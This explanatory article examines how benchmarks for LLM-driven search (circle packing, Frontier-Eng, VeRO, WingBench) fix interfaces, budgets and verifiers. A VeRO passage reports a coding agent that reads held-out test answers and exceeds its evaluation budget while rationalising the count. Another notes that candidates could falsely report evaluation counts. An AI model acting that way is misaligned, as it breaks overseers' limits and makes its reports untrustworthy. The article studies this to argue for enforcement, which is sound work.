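# Separating a benchmark's evaluation protocol from the search methods it tests

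## What a benchmark fixes and what it leaves to the search method

A benchmark in artificial intelligence is a set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, and researchers use it to compare systems built by different groups. In most benchmarks, a system answers each question once, and the answer is right or wrong. In a newer kind, the system starts from a working but mediocre solution, such as a program, a motor controller or a wing shape, and raises its score by improving that solution over many attempts. Results depend heavily on how the system uses its attempts, and researchers keep inventing new ways to use them. The designer of such a benchmark has to decide what stays the same for every competitor.

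Those common parts are the *evaluation protocol*. It includes the task interface (what a competitor may read and change), the verifier (the program that checks and scores each attempt), the interaction budget (how many attempts a competitor may make or how much money it may spend), and the rule that turns several runs into one reported score. A competitor's procedure for deciding what to try next is its *search method*. The principle at issue is that the protocol should stay the same for every search method.

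### Packing circles in a square

Much of the research on this subject uses the same small geometry problem, which is the first test in *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025). The task is to place 26 circles inside a square with sides of length 1, without overlaps, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. A solution is a list of 78 numbers: two coordinates and a radius for each circle. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) points out that a computer can easily check such a list. A short program checks that every circle lies inside the square and that the centres of each of the 325 pairs are at least as far apart as the sum of their two radii, then adds up all the radii.

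Finding a good list is much harder. Twenty-five equal circles in a five-by-five grid each have a radius of 0.1, so their radii add up to 2.5. Adding a 26th circle in one of the gaps brings the total to about 2.541. *ThetaEvolve* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) reports a best human result of 2.634.

Current systems work on the problem in a loop. A language model writes a program that computes the 78 numbers, the computer runs it, and the verifier scores the result. The next prompt contains earlier programs with their scores and a request for a better program. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), the white paper on a Google DeepMind system that much later work imitates, gives the cycle in six lines of pseudocode: draw a parent program and a few others from a database, build a prompt, generate an edit, apply it, run the evaluator, and store the result. AlphaEvolve reached 2.63586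 this way. Several later systems have reached 2.63598 but no higher; *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) lists three at 2.635983 and a fourth at 2.635982.

With the final scores tied, claims of progress on this task have shifted to efficiency. Lange and colleagues stress that ShinkaEvolve needed only 150 evaluations, where they say earlier approaches typically took thousands. A table of record scores cannot settle that claim because it shows the solutions found but omits most of the details about how much effort they took and what each system was given at the start. A benchmark of such search loops should measure how good a solution a system finds with a stated amount of effort, across enough different tasks that the results don't apply only to circle packing.

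### The task and the run in symbols

Chi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier-Eng*, set out the exercise in a compact form. Their benchmark has 47 engineering tasks, including battery charging schedules, memory allocators and steel towers, and they describe each task as a triple:

τ = (C, x₀, E)

The context, C, is everything a competitor may read but not alter, such as the problem statement, the constraints and any reference data. The starting solution, x₀, is valid but possibly naive. The evaluator, or verifier, E, is a fixed program that the competitor does not control. For any candidate x, it returns v(x), which is 1 if x meets every hard constraint and 0 otherwise, and a score s(x), which is meaningful only when v(x) = 1. In the circle problem, C would contain the rules, x₀ could be the grid with its one extra circle, and E would be the short checking program.

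A competitor A then has a budget of B steps. At step t it proposes a candidate on the basis of the context and the history so far:

xₜ = A(C, Hₜ₋₁), where Hₜ₋₁ = {(x₀, v₀, s₀), …, (xₜ₋₁, vₜ₋₁, sₜ₋₁)}

The verifier returns vₜ and sₜ, and the new entry joins the history. An invalid candidate uses up a step just as a valid one does. The result of the run is the best valid score within the budget:

S = max { sₜ : 0 ≤ t ≤ B and vₜ = 1 }

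The maximum includes step 0, and Chi and colleagues admit a task only if its starting solution is valid, so no method can finish below its starting point. Average quality doesn't affect the maximum, so a method that produces ninety-nine broken programs and one excellent one beats a method that produces a hundred good ones. Yuksekgonul and colleagues build on this feature of discovery problems by training their model to favour the rare best attempt, where ordinary reinforcement learning would raise the average.

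These formulas do not depend on what happens inside A. Classical black-box optimisation, in which an algorithm can query a function but cannot see its formula, has the same outer loop. In *A Closer Look at Agentic BBO*, Chen, Tan and colleagues (2026) write this loop as Hₜ₋₁ → xₜ → yₜ → Hₜ, where yₜ is the returned value. They run both decades-old numerical optimisers and new language-model agents through it.

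### Search methods and proposer models

The symbol A covers both the *proposer model* and the search method around it. The proposer model is the language model that writes each candidate. The search method determines which earlier attempts go into the prompt, how many candidates to draw from one prompt, and when to drop a line of work. Chi and colleagues call these two parts the proposal mechanism and the search strategy. A score from a single run measures the two parts together, but researchers can vary one and hold the other fixed. One Frontier-Eng experiment compares nine models under a single search framework, and another runs two of those models under three frameworks.

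Search methods have changed almost as fast as proposer models. The oldest and simplest is repeated sampling, which sends the same prompt many times and keeps the best result. A slightly more complex method is to keep modifying the best program found so far. In *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026) derive two larger families of methods from this greedy procedure by changing the rule that picks which earlier program to modify next.

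- **Evolutionary search** keeps an archive of scored programs, draws parents from it with some preference for high scores and some for variety, and has the model alter or combine them. AlphaEvolve, its open-source reimplementation OpenEvolve, and ShinkaEvolve all belong here.
- **Tree search** records which candidate came from which and balances promising branches against neglected ones. *Wider or Deeper?* (2025) describes a version, AB-MCTS, that chooses at each point between a fresh alternative and a further refinement, since a language model can give a new output to the same prompt indefinitely.
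- **Test-time training** updates the proposer model's weights during the run, using its own scored attempts as training data. Yuksekgonul and colleagues do this for 50 rounds of 512 attempts each on a single problem.
- **Open-ended agents** follow no fixed recipe between submissions. In the systems that Chen and colleagues study, the agent may read files, analyse past results, write its own optimiser and run it, all before it submits one candidate.

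In the last two families, test-time training and open-ended agents, the method and the model are hard to separate. In test-time training, the search updates the proposer, and in an open-ended agent, the model's output largely determines how the search proceeds. A protocol can accommodate both if it deals only with A as a whole, without assuming a frozen model inside a fixed procedure.

### The separation principle

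Chi and colleagues write under the heading "Protocol separation" that their protocol is "deliberately independent of any particular search algorithm". It applies the same task interface, verifier semantics and interaction budget to evolutionary search, tree-based exploration, simple iterative refinement and any future strategy. They want the benchmark to remain a stable reference point as search methods change.

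"Verifier semantics" refers to what a verifier's verdicts mean. If one checker forbids any overlap in a circle packing and another allows a very small one, "valid" means something different for each. Budgets can also contain assumptions about the search method. A budget of 100 generations of 20 programs assumes that the method keeps a population, which an open-ended agent does not. A rule that every candidate must be an edit of an earlier one excludes repeated sampling.

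Other groups divide the work in much the same way. Novikov and colleagues made this division for users of the tool AlphaEvolve before it was applied to competitors in this benchmark. In their overview diagram, a human defines the "What?" (evaluation criteria, a starting solution and optional background knowledge), and AlphaEvolve works out the "How?". In *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026), competitors improve the code around a language model. An optimizer there is "any program satisfying the interface" that keeps to a fixed disclosure rule and budget, and it cannot access the final test cases until it has nominated its answer. Chen and colleagues fix the outer loop and the scoring, and vary only what the agent knows and which tools it has. They chose this design because earlier studies had used such different tasks and set-ups that their results were hard to compare.

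The Frontier-Eng paragraph states a design commitment that is broader than the experiments behind it. Chi and colleagues ran two evolutionary methods, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, and one tree search, AB-MCTS. All three call a model, score the output and store the result. The experiments show that the interface can serve more than one method, but they are weak evidence about test-time training or open-ended agents and no evidence about strategies that do not exist yet. The leaderboard on the project's website, Einsia AI's *Frontier-Engineering Bench* (2026), uses only verifier outputs, with no language model acting as judge, so coding style alone does not raise a method's score.

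### Why a comparison needs one protocol

A little arithmetic shows what goes wrong without a common protocol. Let S(m, p) be the score of method m under protocol p. One group publishes S(1, p) for its new method, and another group has already published S(2, q) for an older one. Adding and subtracting S(2, p) gives:

S(1, p) − S(2, q)
= [S(1, p) − S(2, p)] + [S(2, p) − S(2, q)]

The first bracket compares two methods under the same conditions. The second measures how much easier or harder protocol p is than protocol q for method 2. The two published numbers give only the sum of the brackets. Calculating each bracket separately also requires the result of method 2 under protocol p.

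In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran OpenEvolve and a newer evolutionary method, EvoX, on circle packing with the same proposer model, objective and evaluator. Each run lasted 200 iterations, and they calculated the expected best score from one run and from forty.

| Method | One run | Best of forty runs |
|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 2.6141 | 2.6360 |
| OpenEvolve | 2.5472 | 2.6234 |

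Comparing the best of forty EvoX runs with a single published run of OpenEvolve would give a gap of 0.0888. Of that, 0.0126 is the difference between the methods at forty runs each, and 0.0762, about 86 percent, is what OpenEvolve gains from thirty-nine more runs. Each forty-run figure depends on the single best run in its set, so even the 0.0126 deserves some caution.

The split also depends on which protocol serves as the common one. At one run each, EvoX leads by 0.0669, five times its lead at forty runs. The same study includes Heilbronn's problem, where the goal is to place points so that the smallest triangle among them is as large as possible. There the order changes with the number of runs. A third method, AdaEvolve, is ahead of EvoX at one run (0.03039 against 0.02955) and behind it at forty (0.03498 against 0.03523). A comparison under a common protocol is therefore fair, but its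 result may not hold under another protocol. The first bracket is always computed under some protocol p, so "method 1 is better" is short for "method 1 is better under p".

Budget is one source of the second bracket, and the prompt is another. Gideoni and colleagues ran the same search method, ShinkaEvolve, on circle packing with two different prompts and changed nothing else. It reached the known bound in all three runs with its default prompt, which contains expert hints and the best known score, but in only one of three with a minimal prompt. Six runs are too few to establish the size of the effect.

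The starting solution can matter more than the search. In results collected by Yuksekgonul and colleagues for a problem in analysis where lower scores are better, ThetaEvolve scored 1.50681 from scratch and 1.50314 when it started from a solution AlphaEvolve had already found. That solution scored 1.50317, so nearly all of the advantage came from the starting point.

A small difference between verifiers can change a score by more than the gap between two methods. Wang and colleagues note that OpenEvolve's circle-packing checker allows violations of up to one millionth and AlphaEvolve's allows none, and they treat the two versions as separate tasks. Shrinking all 26 radii by a millionth to correct for this lowers their sum by 0.000026. ThetaEvolve's lead over the original AlphaEvolve score, about 0.00012, is larger than that correction, but its lead over ShinkaEvolve, 0.00000025, is about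 a hundred times smaller.

Published scores can be hard to compare because the systems behind them may use different models, so the competing method should be rerun under matched conditions. *optimize_anything* (2026), a paper on a general text optimiser, first compares its circle-packing score with published ones, then reports a rerun of OpenEvolve under matched conditions with the same proposer model. The paper's system scored 2.63598 after 63 evaluations, and OpenEvolve scored 2.6307 after 200. If the models had differed, a better model could have accounted for the whole difference in scores.

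Such reruns cost money and need access to the older method's code. AlphaEvolve is closed-source, so Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve instead and listed AlphaEvolve's published scores only for reference. They noted that AlphaEvolve's budget was unknown and probably much higher than theirs. A benchmark with a fixed protocol p supplies the missing term in advance. Whoever enters method 2 produces S(2, p), and the developers of method 1 can subtract it years later if p has not changed.

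## The task interface: what a method may see, change and submit

A search method A computes each candidate as xₜ = A(C, Hₜ₋₁), where C is the context and H is the history. The task interface determines what C contains, what form a submission x takes, and how much of H the method can see. A designer makes six choices: the readable context, the starting solution, the region a method may edit, the format of a candidate, the feedback after each evaluation, and the history that stays available later in the run.

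Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026), in *VeRO*, spell these choices out more fully than most. In their benchmark, coding agents (language models with tools for editing files and running commands) try to improve a second, simpler AI agent by rewriting its code. The second agent, called the target agent, is the candidate. In the symbols used so far, one step of the loop is:

xₜ₊₁ = A(f(x₀, r₀, …, xₜ, rₜ), C)

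Here rᵢ is the record of evaluating candidate xᵢ, including the test questions and the target agent's answers, intermediate steps and scores. The formula adds a function f, which Ursekar and colleagues call the observation interface. It determines which earlier versions a competitor can inspect, whether it gets full logs or summary statistics, whether it sees single questions or only averages, and which tools it must call to get this information. The formula in *Frontier-Eng* gives the competitor the whole history, which is equivalent to an f that removes nothing. Changing f changes the search problem, even if the tasks, verifier and budget stay the same.

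### The six choices in practice

The context a method can read can be very short. Chen and colleagues give each agent a page of instructions common to all agents and a task card with the objective, the budget, the candidate format and whatever task information that run exposes. But a few extra sentences can help a lot. When Gideoni and colleagues compared two prompts for ShinkaEvolve on circle packing, expert hints seemed to help. The hints were to place larger circles in the middle and smaller ones at the edges, and to try certain named optimisation routines.

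The best instructions for a competitor may also depend on the agent it has to improve. Ursekar and colleagues wrote several instruction templates and tried them on the target agents Pawn (four tools and a 25-line prompt) and Knight (six tools and a 140-line prompt). On 890 factual questions, Pawn averaged 57.9 percent after optimisation under a long template with a library of design patterns, and 53.7 percent under a minimal one. Knight did better under the minimal template, averaging 68.7 percent compared with 66.6 percent under the long one. Each average comes from at most four runs, and the standard deviation across Pawn's runs was five to seven points, so the reversal is suggestive at best.

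The starting solution limits how much a method can gain. On GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches and several steps of reasoning, Pawn began at 19.5 percent and gained at most 11.5 points, while Knight began at 43.7 percent and gained at most 6.9. A very weak start can also change the skill being tested. *HarnessOpt-Bench* supplies a working but untuned agent on three of its four tasks, which test the ability to improve an agent. On the fourth, it supplies a stub that scores zero, so that task tests the ability to build one.

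The editable region keeps competitors from winning by trivial means, such as replacing the target agent's language model with a stronger one. VeRO's rules list the permitted models, programming interfaces and files. In HarnessOpt-Bench, a competitor may add, change or delete any file outside a few protected paths. The target's model, environment and verifier stay fixed, and changing any of them counts as creating a different task.

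One comparison in VeRO suggests how much the editable region matters. Ursekar and colleagues ran their own coding agent on five tasks, first with free access to the target's code and then with access only to prompts, tool descriptions and parameters. The average score was 0.61 with free access and 0.54 with restricted access, against 0.50 for the unimproved target. They also ran GEPA, an evolutionary method that edits the same restricted components, and its average was 0.54 too. That tie is partly a result of averaging, because the two methods' scores differed on individual tasks. On GAIA, the score was 0.21 with GEPA and 0.11 with the restricted coding agent, while on a customer-service task it was 0.38 with GEPA and 0.42 with the agent. With three runs per task, there is reasonable evidence that the region matters, but little to show that the choice of algorithm doesn't.

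A candidate can be anything from a handful of settings to an entire codebase. *RAISE* (2026) is near the narrow end of this range. It compares algorithms for configuring systems in which a language model answers questions using retrieved documents. Every algorithm calls the same function, `evaluate(config)`, on the same data, 30 times per run. No algorithm can change the pipeline behind the function, which keeps the comparison clean but excludes methods that would redesign the pipeline.

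A strict format can serve very different programs. *InteractBench* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) collects 322 programming-contest problems in which a program must query a judge program for hidden information. The two run as separate processes and exchange text messages, so an entrant can use any programming language as long as the program follows the message rules, which include sending each query immediately instead of leaving it in a buffer. A correct algorithm with a formatting mistake therefore fails. Li and colleagues found that code written by language models often violates the protocol, and they record these violations separately from wrong answers.

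A benchmark can also give different amounts of feedback on different cases. HarnessOpt-Bench divides its cases into development, validation and test sets. On the development set, a competitor sees every case, its outcome and a full trace of the target agent's actions, which helps it find faults. On the validation set, it sees only an average score, which helps it choose between versions. It learns nothing about the test set during the search.

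The last choice is which records of earlier attempts a method can see, and in what form. Chen and colleagues keep long histories in files rather than in the prompt, so an agent has to decide to look at them. Ursekar and colleagues tried two ways of presenting the same records on a set of 89 command-line tasks. The improved target agent passed 37.1 percent of the tasks when the records came with dedicated viewing tools, and 30.3 percent, no better than at the start, when they were simply put in a folder. Each figure comes from a single run, and Ursekar and colleagues decline to attribute the gap to the presentation. The experiment does show that "access to the full history" can describe two quite different working conditions.

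### How agents with different tools can share an interface

Ursekar and colleagues derive six requirements for a fair comparison of coding agents:

1. Versioning: the runner saves every change to the target agent as a separate snapshot.
2. Budget enforcement: it counts evaluations and blocks any request beyond the limit.
3. Permission control: it blocks access to held-out test data, forbidden models and protected files.
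4. Reproducible execution: it locks software versions and isolates each evaluation, so that the same snapshot gets consistent results.
5. Structured tracing: it records inputs, outputs, intermediate steps and scores in enough detail to guide the search.
6. A standardised observation interface: it applies the same f to every competitor.

The last requirement is the difficult one because coding agents come with their own tools. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has built-in commands for editing files and searching the web, and other agents have different ones. Making them all use the same tools would mean partly rebuilding the agents being tested.

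VeRO uses hooks, small pieces of code that run automatically when an agent takes a certain kind of action. When an agent changes a file, a hook saves the new version, whichever tool the agent used. Every evaluation request goes through one gate, which checks the remaining budget, runs the requested version, stores the results and deducts the run from the budget. Data viewers control which questions an agent can read. The same rule applies to a request however the agent phrases it.

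This arrangement gives every agent the same permissions, but it may suit some agents better than others. With the same language model throughout, unmodified Claude Code averaged 0.53 on the five tasks, Claude Code with VeRO's tools 0.55, and VeRO's own agent 0.61. Ursekar and colleagues take these figures as evidence that their infrastructure is necessary for real gains. However, the larger gain, from 0.55 to 0.61, came with the switch from Claude Code to an agent that the benchmark's designers wrote around their own tools, so it mixes the effect of the interface with the effect of the agent.

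### Limits that exist only in the prompt

An easier alternative is to describe the limits and trust the agent to follow them. Ursekar and colleagues tested this on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions that they split into 98 for training and 100 for testing. They gave Claude Code unrestricted command-line access and a prompt that allowed at most eight evaluations on the training questions and prohibited looking at test questions or answers and changing the evaluation code. Nothing in the environment enforced these rules. Afterwards a second model, GPT-5.4, checked each of the agent's 258 messages against a list of permitted and forbidden actions.

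It flagged ten messages, four about test data and six about the budget. While waiting for an evaluation to finish, the agent printed the first test question and its correct answer to check the dataset's structure. It later looked at more test questions the same way. The agent also counted nine distinct training evaluations, one more than the limit, but reasoned that this was "within 8 budget if we count v1 as shared", since it had evaluated one version twice.

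The count of ten violations overstates what happened. All six budget flags refer to the same overrun of one evaluation, and two of the four data flags are for the command and output of a single action. All ten also come from one run, and Ursekar and colleagues do not show that the agent used the answers it saw. Their prompt was also partly inconsistent. One rule allowed evaluations only on training and validation questions, but the suggested workflow began with an evaluation on the test questions, and the budget included eight validation runs on a dataset that had no validation questions.

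Even one run shows that a capable agent can break a rule it has read, without any apparent plan to cheat. The inconsistencies strengthen the case for enforcement, because two agents may interpret the same written rule differently. HarnessOpt-Bench, which builds on VeRO, keeps the held-out cases, access credentials and budget controls outside the competitor's sandbox.

### A contract with three calls

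For tasks where a candidate is a list of numbers, the interface can be much smaller. In *WingBench* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), competitors design aircraft wings for flight near the speed of sound. A wing is a list of 38 numbers, and the aim is a high ratio of lift to drag. An accurate airflow simulation takes about 30 processor-core hours per wing. A *surrogate*, a learned model that approximates the simulation, gives an estimate in about a second but can be badly wrong about unusual shapes. In one run, a method may use up to 4,096 surrogate estimates and 32 simulations.

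A new method has to supply three functions, and may supply a fourth for setting up. In simplified form, the runner does the following:

```
method.start(ctx)                        # optional
for k = 0, 1, 2, ..., 32:
    if k is 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32:
        grade(method.recommend())        # grade stays hidden
    if k < 32:
        wing = method.propose(ctx)       # 38 numbers
        method.observe(simulate(wing))   # score or failure code
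```

The object ctx contains the task, the permitted range of each number, the history, the remaining budgets and a function for querying the surrogate. The runner treats propose as a function that returns 38 numbers, and the contract does not specify how it works. One of the baselines uses CMA-ES, a classical algorithm that draws designs from a probability distribution and shifts the distribution towards those that did well. Its propose function runs 128 surrogate estimates and returns the most promising wing, and its observe function updates the distribution. For an agent, a call to propose could start a long session in which a language model reads data, writes analysis code and perhaps runs CMA-ES itself. Yang and colleagues recorded about half an hour of such work per simulation.

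The agents in the published study ran under a separate session controller, which Yang and colleagues did not release. The three calls therefore let newcomers enter the benchmark, but they only partly describe the original experiment.

The published study also shows that methods can have unequal information even when they share the same task and query limits. During development, Yang and colleagues accumulated 62 simulation results, nearly twice as many as a method can obtain in a whole run. They gave these results to the four baselines that use the surrogate, and those that learn from feedback used them as training data. The agents did not receive the results, and neither did SMAC3, a standard optimiser that ran without the surrogate.

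The agents also had an advantage, because they could study a large public collection of earlier wing simulations. Before running any simulations of their own, they recommended 90 wings, and 64 passed the benchmark's checks, compared with between 7 and 13 out of 30 for each of the four baselines. After 32 simulations at the middle lift setting, the best agent wings and those of the strongest adaptive baseline had the same average ratio, 33.04. This tie does not establish that the two groups search equally well, since they began with different data and used different amounts of computation. Yang and colleagues make the same point and present comparisons between the groups as descriptive rather than as rankings.

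The interface let both groups attempt the same task, but their contexts contained unequal data, and a list of function names does not specify what a context contains. For future entries, the runner has a closed track, in which every method may use the source data and the 62 results, and an open track, which also allows all the benchmark's public records.

### When a better formulation looks like a better method

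The candidate format can matter more than the search method. The clearest case comes from Gideoni and colleagues, who took nine open mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper and gave each method $20 per problem. They compared ShinkaEvolve with two deliberately simple methods. The first is repeated sampling. The second generates programs in batches and adds to each new prompt three programs picked at random from those in the previous batch that ran without errors. Neither prefers high-scoring programs as parents. All three methods used the same model family, minimal prompts and problem formulations.

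Repeated sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and the batch method did so on six. Gideoni and colleagues had the budget for only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so these counts could easily shift by one or two. On one of the nine, the uncertainty inequality, all the methods reached 0.3521, as AlphaEvolve had.

The problem concerns an even function f and its Fourier transform, which describes f as a mixture of waves. Both must be zero or negative at the origin. For each of the two, take the distance from the origin beyond which it never again drops below zero. The product of the two distances cannot be arbitrarily small, and the task is to find an f that makes it as small as possible. Searching over all functions is impossible, so AlphaEvolve's formulation considers only functions of this form:

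f(x) = [α₀H₀(z) + α₁H₄(z) + α₂H₈(z) + α₃H₁₂(z)] · e^(−πx²), with z = √(2π)·x

The H's are Hermite polynomials, a standard family, and a candidate is a choice of the four coefficients α₀ to α₃. Mathematicians had already reached 0.3523 this way, so automated search improved the result by 0.0002.

Gideoni and colleagues then changed the formulation by allowing eight coefficients instead of four and rescaling the polynomials to avoid numerical errors at high orders. Setting the last four coefficients to zero gives every function in the old formulation, so the best possible result could not get worse. With the same $20 budget, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods reached 0.3482.

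Suppose a research group had introduced a new search method together with the eight-coefficient formulation, and had compared its result with the published 0.3521. Write p for the new formulation and q for the old one, with method 1 as the newcomer and method 2 as any of the three tested here. If the newcomer also reaches 0.3482, the split from the previous section gives:

S(1, p) − S(2, q) = [S(1, p) − S(2, p)] + [S(2, p) − S(2, q)]
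−0.0039 = 0 + (−0.0039)

To four decimal places, the entire improvement comes from the formulation. The group would have reported a real mathematical advance, about twenty times larger than the previous one made by automated search, and credited it to a search method that contributed nothing to the difference. This could happen without anyone acting in bad faith, because choosing a good formulation is part of solving a problem, and people trying to set a record have good reason to do it.

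This example is unusually clear because a few coefficients are easy to optimise and every method reaches the same minimum. On harder problems, methods can differ widely within one formulation. For the kissing number in 11 dimensions, which is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central one, ShinkaEvolve found an arrangement of 402 and the simple methods found 438, while AlphaEvolve, with an unknown budget and more expert knowledge, reached 593. In both cases, the older method has to be rerun under the new interface to measure how much of an improvement comes from the interface and how much from the search method.

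### Whether an interface can be neutral

An interface can be the same for every method and still favor some of them, and there are good reasons to think that no interface is neutral. For example, ShinkaEvolve often asks its model for an edit to an existing file, whereas the two simple methods ask for complete programs. An interface that accepted only edits would handicap the simple methods. One that accepts complete programs and counts each as a single attempt may handicap ShinkaEvolve, because each small edit uses up an attempt, just as a large rewrite does.

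Gideoni and colleagues may have encountered this effect. On ten contest problems in heuristic optimisation, with 50 programs per method, both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight. They suggest file edits and ShinkaEvolve's strictly sequential search as possible explanations, but did not test either. In the mathematical experiments, where the limit was in dollars, edits did not noticeably lower ShinkaEvolve's cost for the results it got. The edit format may therefore explain some of the difference, but probably not all of it.

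Task descriptions raise a harder problem because they help only methods that can use text. A WingBench agent can make use of the fact that a parameter is the wing's sweep. In one logged run, an agent returned to an earlier design after a failed simulation and changed only the sweep, to test whether the sweep had caused the failure. CMA-ES receives the sweep as one of 38 unlabelled coordinates. Removing the labels for every method would give them all the same information, but it would also keep language models from applying their background knowledge, which is a main reason for using them.

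The objection shows that a benchmark score does not measure search ability in the abstract, but methods can still be compared if the conditions are the same and readers know what they were. Researchers should therefore publish at least the full prompt, the starting solution, the editable files, and any data that only some competitors had. Because Yang and colleagues disclosed the 62 results, readers can discount the comparison accordingly. Gideoni and colleagues likewise ask anyone who announces a discovery to disclose the domain knowledge that went into the prompts and starting programs.

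Publishing the interface does not show how much a ranking depends on it. Testing that requires changing the interface deliberately, as VeRO does by varying the instructions, the editable regions and the presentation of the history. If method 1 beats method 2 with and without expert hints, and with edits as well as with full programs, the choice of interface matters little for that pair. If the order flips, the results show which conditions each method needs. Testing four versions of an interface takes four times as many runs, and in VeRO's command-line tasks one full evaluation of one candidate costs about $180. Most groups will therefore be able to vary only one or two elements. The prompt is probably the best place to start, because it is easy to change and has made a visible difference.

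When the concern is how much information methods receive, a benchmark can report separate results for each level of information, as WingBench's two tracks do for prior data. A numerical optimiser and an agent could then be compared without labels, and the agent's results with labels could be reported alongside to show how much it gains from reading them.

None of this helps a method that the interface excludes. WingBench requires simulations to run one at a time, so a method designed to test wings in parallel batches would have to be changed to enter. RAISE cannot accept a method that would rewrite the pipeline. Accommodating such methods requires a new version of the interface, with its results kept separate from the old ones. WingBench has adopted that policy for changes to its meshing, solver, budget or handling of failures.

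## The verifier: what counts as a valid solution and what score it gets

WingBench's verifier includes its meshing, solver settings and handling of failures. A benchmark has to keep its verifier's code unchanged, but the same code can still give the same candidate a different verdict if the machine, random seeds or starting data change.

For *AgentProofBench*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) had language models write checking programs for tasks in online work tools such as Slack and Box, then froze the programs. One task is to assign a garden plot to a person named Rashida and keep the plot's initial status. That status was "Active" when a model wrote one of the checkers, and the model hard-coded "Active" as the required value. Ning and colleagues then changed the starting status to "Dormant" and ran the same checker again. It rejected work that correctly left the plot dormant and accepted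 work that wrongly changed it to "Active", so a pass no longer meant that the agent had kept the initial status.

### What has to stay fixed besides the code

When a score depends on speed, the hardware is part of the verifier. Three tasks in *Frontier-Eng* score encryption or hashing code by its speed in megabits per second, so a faster processor raises the score of an unchanged program.

Time limits have a similar effect on validity. WingBench allows 30 minutes for meshing, which divides the air around a wing into small cells, and two hours for each of three airflow simulations. A simulation that takes 125 minutes on one machine fails there but could succeed on a slightly faster one. Yang and colleagues found that time limits caused 31 percent of the failures among their five baseline methods. If those outcomes counted as unknown, the share of simulations that return a score could be between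 34 and 54 percent. A benchmark that sets a limit in seconds should therefore specify the machine. AgentProofBench limits each check to 60 seconds and 80 operations on the web service, and only the operation limit allows the same amount of work on every computer.

When a verifier runs a simulation with chance events, the score depends on the random seed, a number that determines the sequence of random draws. For such tasks, *Frontier-Eng* defines a candidate's score as its expected score and approximates it by averaging several runs with fixed seeds. A group that used different seeds or fewer runs would get different scores for the same candidates.

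### Who writes the score

A score is also worthless if the candidate can set it. Chi and colleagues make the evaluator's code and reference data read-only and run each candidate in a temporary directory that contains only the files the task declares accessible. The runner reads the score from the verifier's own output and ignores any file the candidate writes. In a beam-design task, for example, the verifier recalculates how much the submitted beam deforms under load, regardless of the figure the candidate reports. Where possible, the verifier also tests candidates with several seeds, random inputs or several scenarios. The encryption tasks generate new keys and texts at run time and compare the output with that of OpenSSL, a standard encryption library, so a program gains nothing by storing answers.

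One of the 47 tasks, the design of a 284-part steel tower, departs from this rule. The verifier computes the tower's weight itself, but the score also depends on a check of how many evaluations the candidate used, and the candidate reports that number. As described, the check could accept a false report. Leakage is also possible because the safeguards don't cover every way an agent might reach the answers or the grader's state.

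### How a penalty can reverse a ranking

Even a perfectly protected score contains choices about what counts as good. The data-centre task in *Frontier-Eng* shows how much can depend on them. A candidate is a policy that determines, hour by hour, which computing jobs to postpone, how much to cool the building, and when to charge or discharge a battery. The verifier simulates four scenarios of 192 hours each, such as a hot summer week with variable renewable power, and compares the results with those of a policy that does almost nothing. The score in each scenario is:

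max(0, 100·√(0.85·c + 0.15·w) − 5·d − 0.5·o)

Here c and w are the fractions by which the policy cuts carbon emissions and water use, d is the number of jobs it drops, and o is the number it finishes late. The final score is the average over the four scenarios.

Suppose policy P cuts both carbon and water by 10 percent and drops two jobs in each scenario, while policy Q cuts both by 5 percent and drops none. Neither finishes any job late.

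| Policy | Before penalties | Score at 5 points per dropped job | Score at 4 points per dropped job |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 31.6 | 21.6 | 23.6 |
| Q | 22.4 | 22.4 | 22.4 |

Q wins under the published rule, but P wins if the penalty for a dropped job is 4 points. The ranking changes at a penalty of about 4.63. Measuring a data centre can't determine which penalty is right, because that depends on how much the designer cares about dropped jobs compared with emissions. A group that copied the simulator exactly and changed only the penalty would be running a different task.

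The square root is another such choice. Raising Q from 0 to 5 percent adds 22.4 points, while raising it from 5 to 10 percent adds only 9.3. Chi and colleagues chose this shape to discourage policies that sacrifice service for large savings.

The floor at zero partly works against that aim. Suppose a policy cuts both quantities by 10 percent everywhere, drops no jobs in three scenarios and drops 20 in the fourth. The floor raises its score in the fourth scenario from −68.4 to 0 and its average from 6.6 to 23.7, which is better than Q's. Once a policy has dropped seven jobs in a scenario at this level of savings, dropping more does not lower its score.

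None of this affects validity, because a policy is invalid only if it takes an action outside the permitted range or crashes in any scenario. If the designers had made "no dropped jobs" a hard constraint, P would have no score. The printed formula is undefined for a policy that raises emissions so much that the sum under the root is negative. The code must handle that case somehow, so the formula alone is not the complete scoring rule.

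### When a small difference is a result

Computers store most decimal numbers only approximately, so two circles that touch exactly may appear to overlap slightly. Many checkers therefore allow small overlaps. This makes close scores in circle packing harder to interpret, such as AlphaEvolve's 2.63586 and the later 2.63598, which differ in the fifth significant digit.

That difference is a real result, because it is several times larger than the correction for a slack of one millionth. *A Power-Diagram Upper Bound for Twenty-Six Variable-Radius Disks in a Square* (Agarwal, 2026) uses a stricter check. It gives the position and radius of each circle to 50 decimal places and treats them as exact fractions. A program then tests 429 conditions, four walls for each circle and one for each of the 325 pairs, in whole-number arithmetic with no rounding and no tolerance. The packing passes, and its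 radii sum to 2.6359830849.

Later digits are less reliable. ShinkaEvolve's headline total, 2.635983283, is 0.0000002 higher than Agarwal's, the best from an exact packing, but this apparent lead came from the slack. Lange and colleagues also report a score of 2.6359777 under AlphaEvolve's exact check, which still rounds to 2.63598 and beats AlphaEvolve but is slightly below Agarwal's total. The headline total alone would not have proved that it depended on slack, because the best possible total is unknown and Agarwal could prove only that it is no more than 2.7169.

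Readers may be unsure how much slack the checker allows, because Lange and colleagues put it at one millionth and Wang and colleagues put it at one ten-millionth. The score's drop of 0.0000056 under the exact check fits the larger figure better, because shrinking all 26 radii by one ten-millionth would lower the score by at most 0.0000026.

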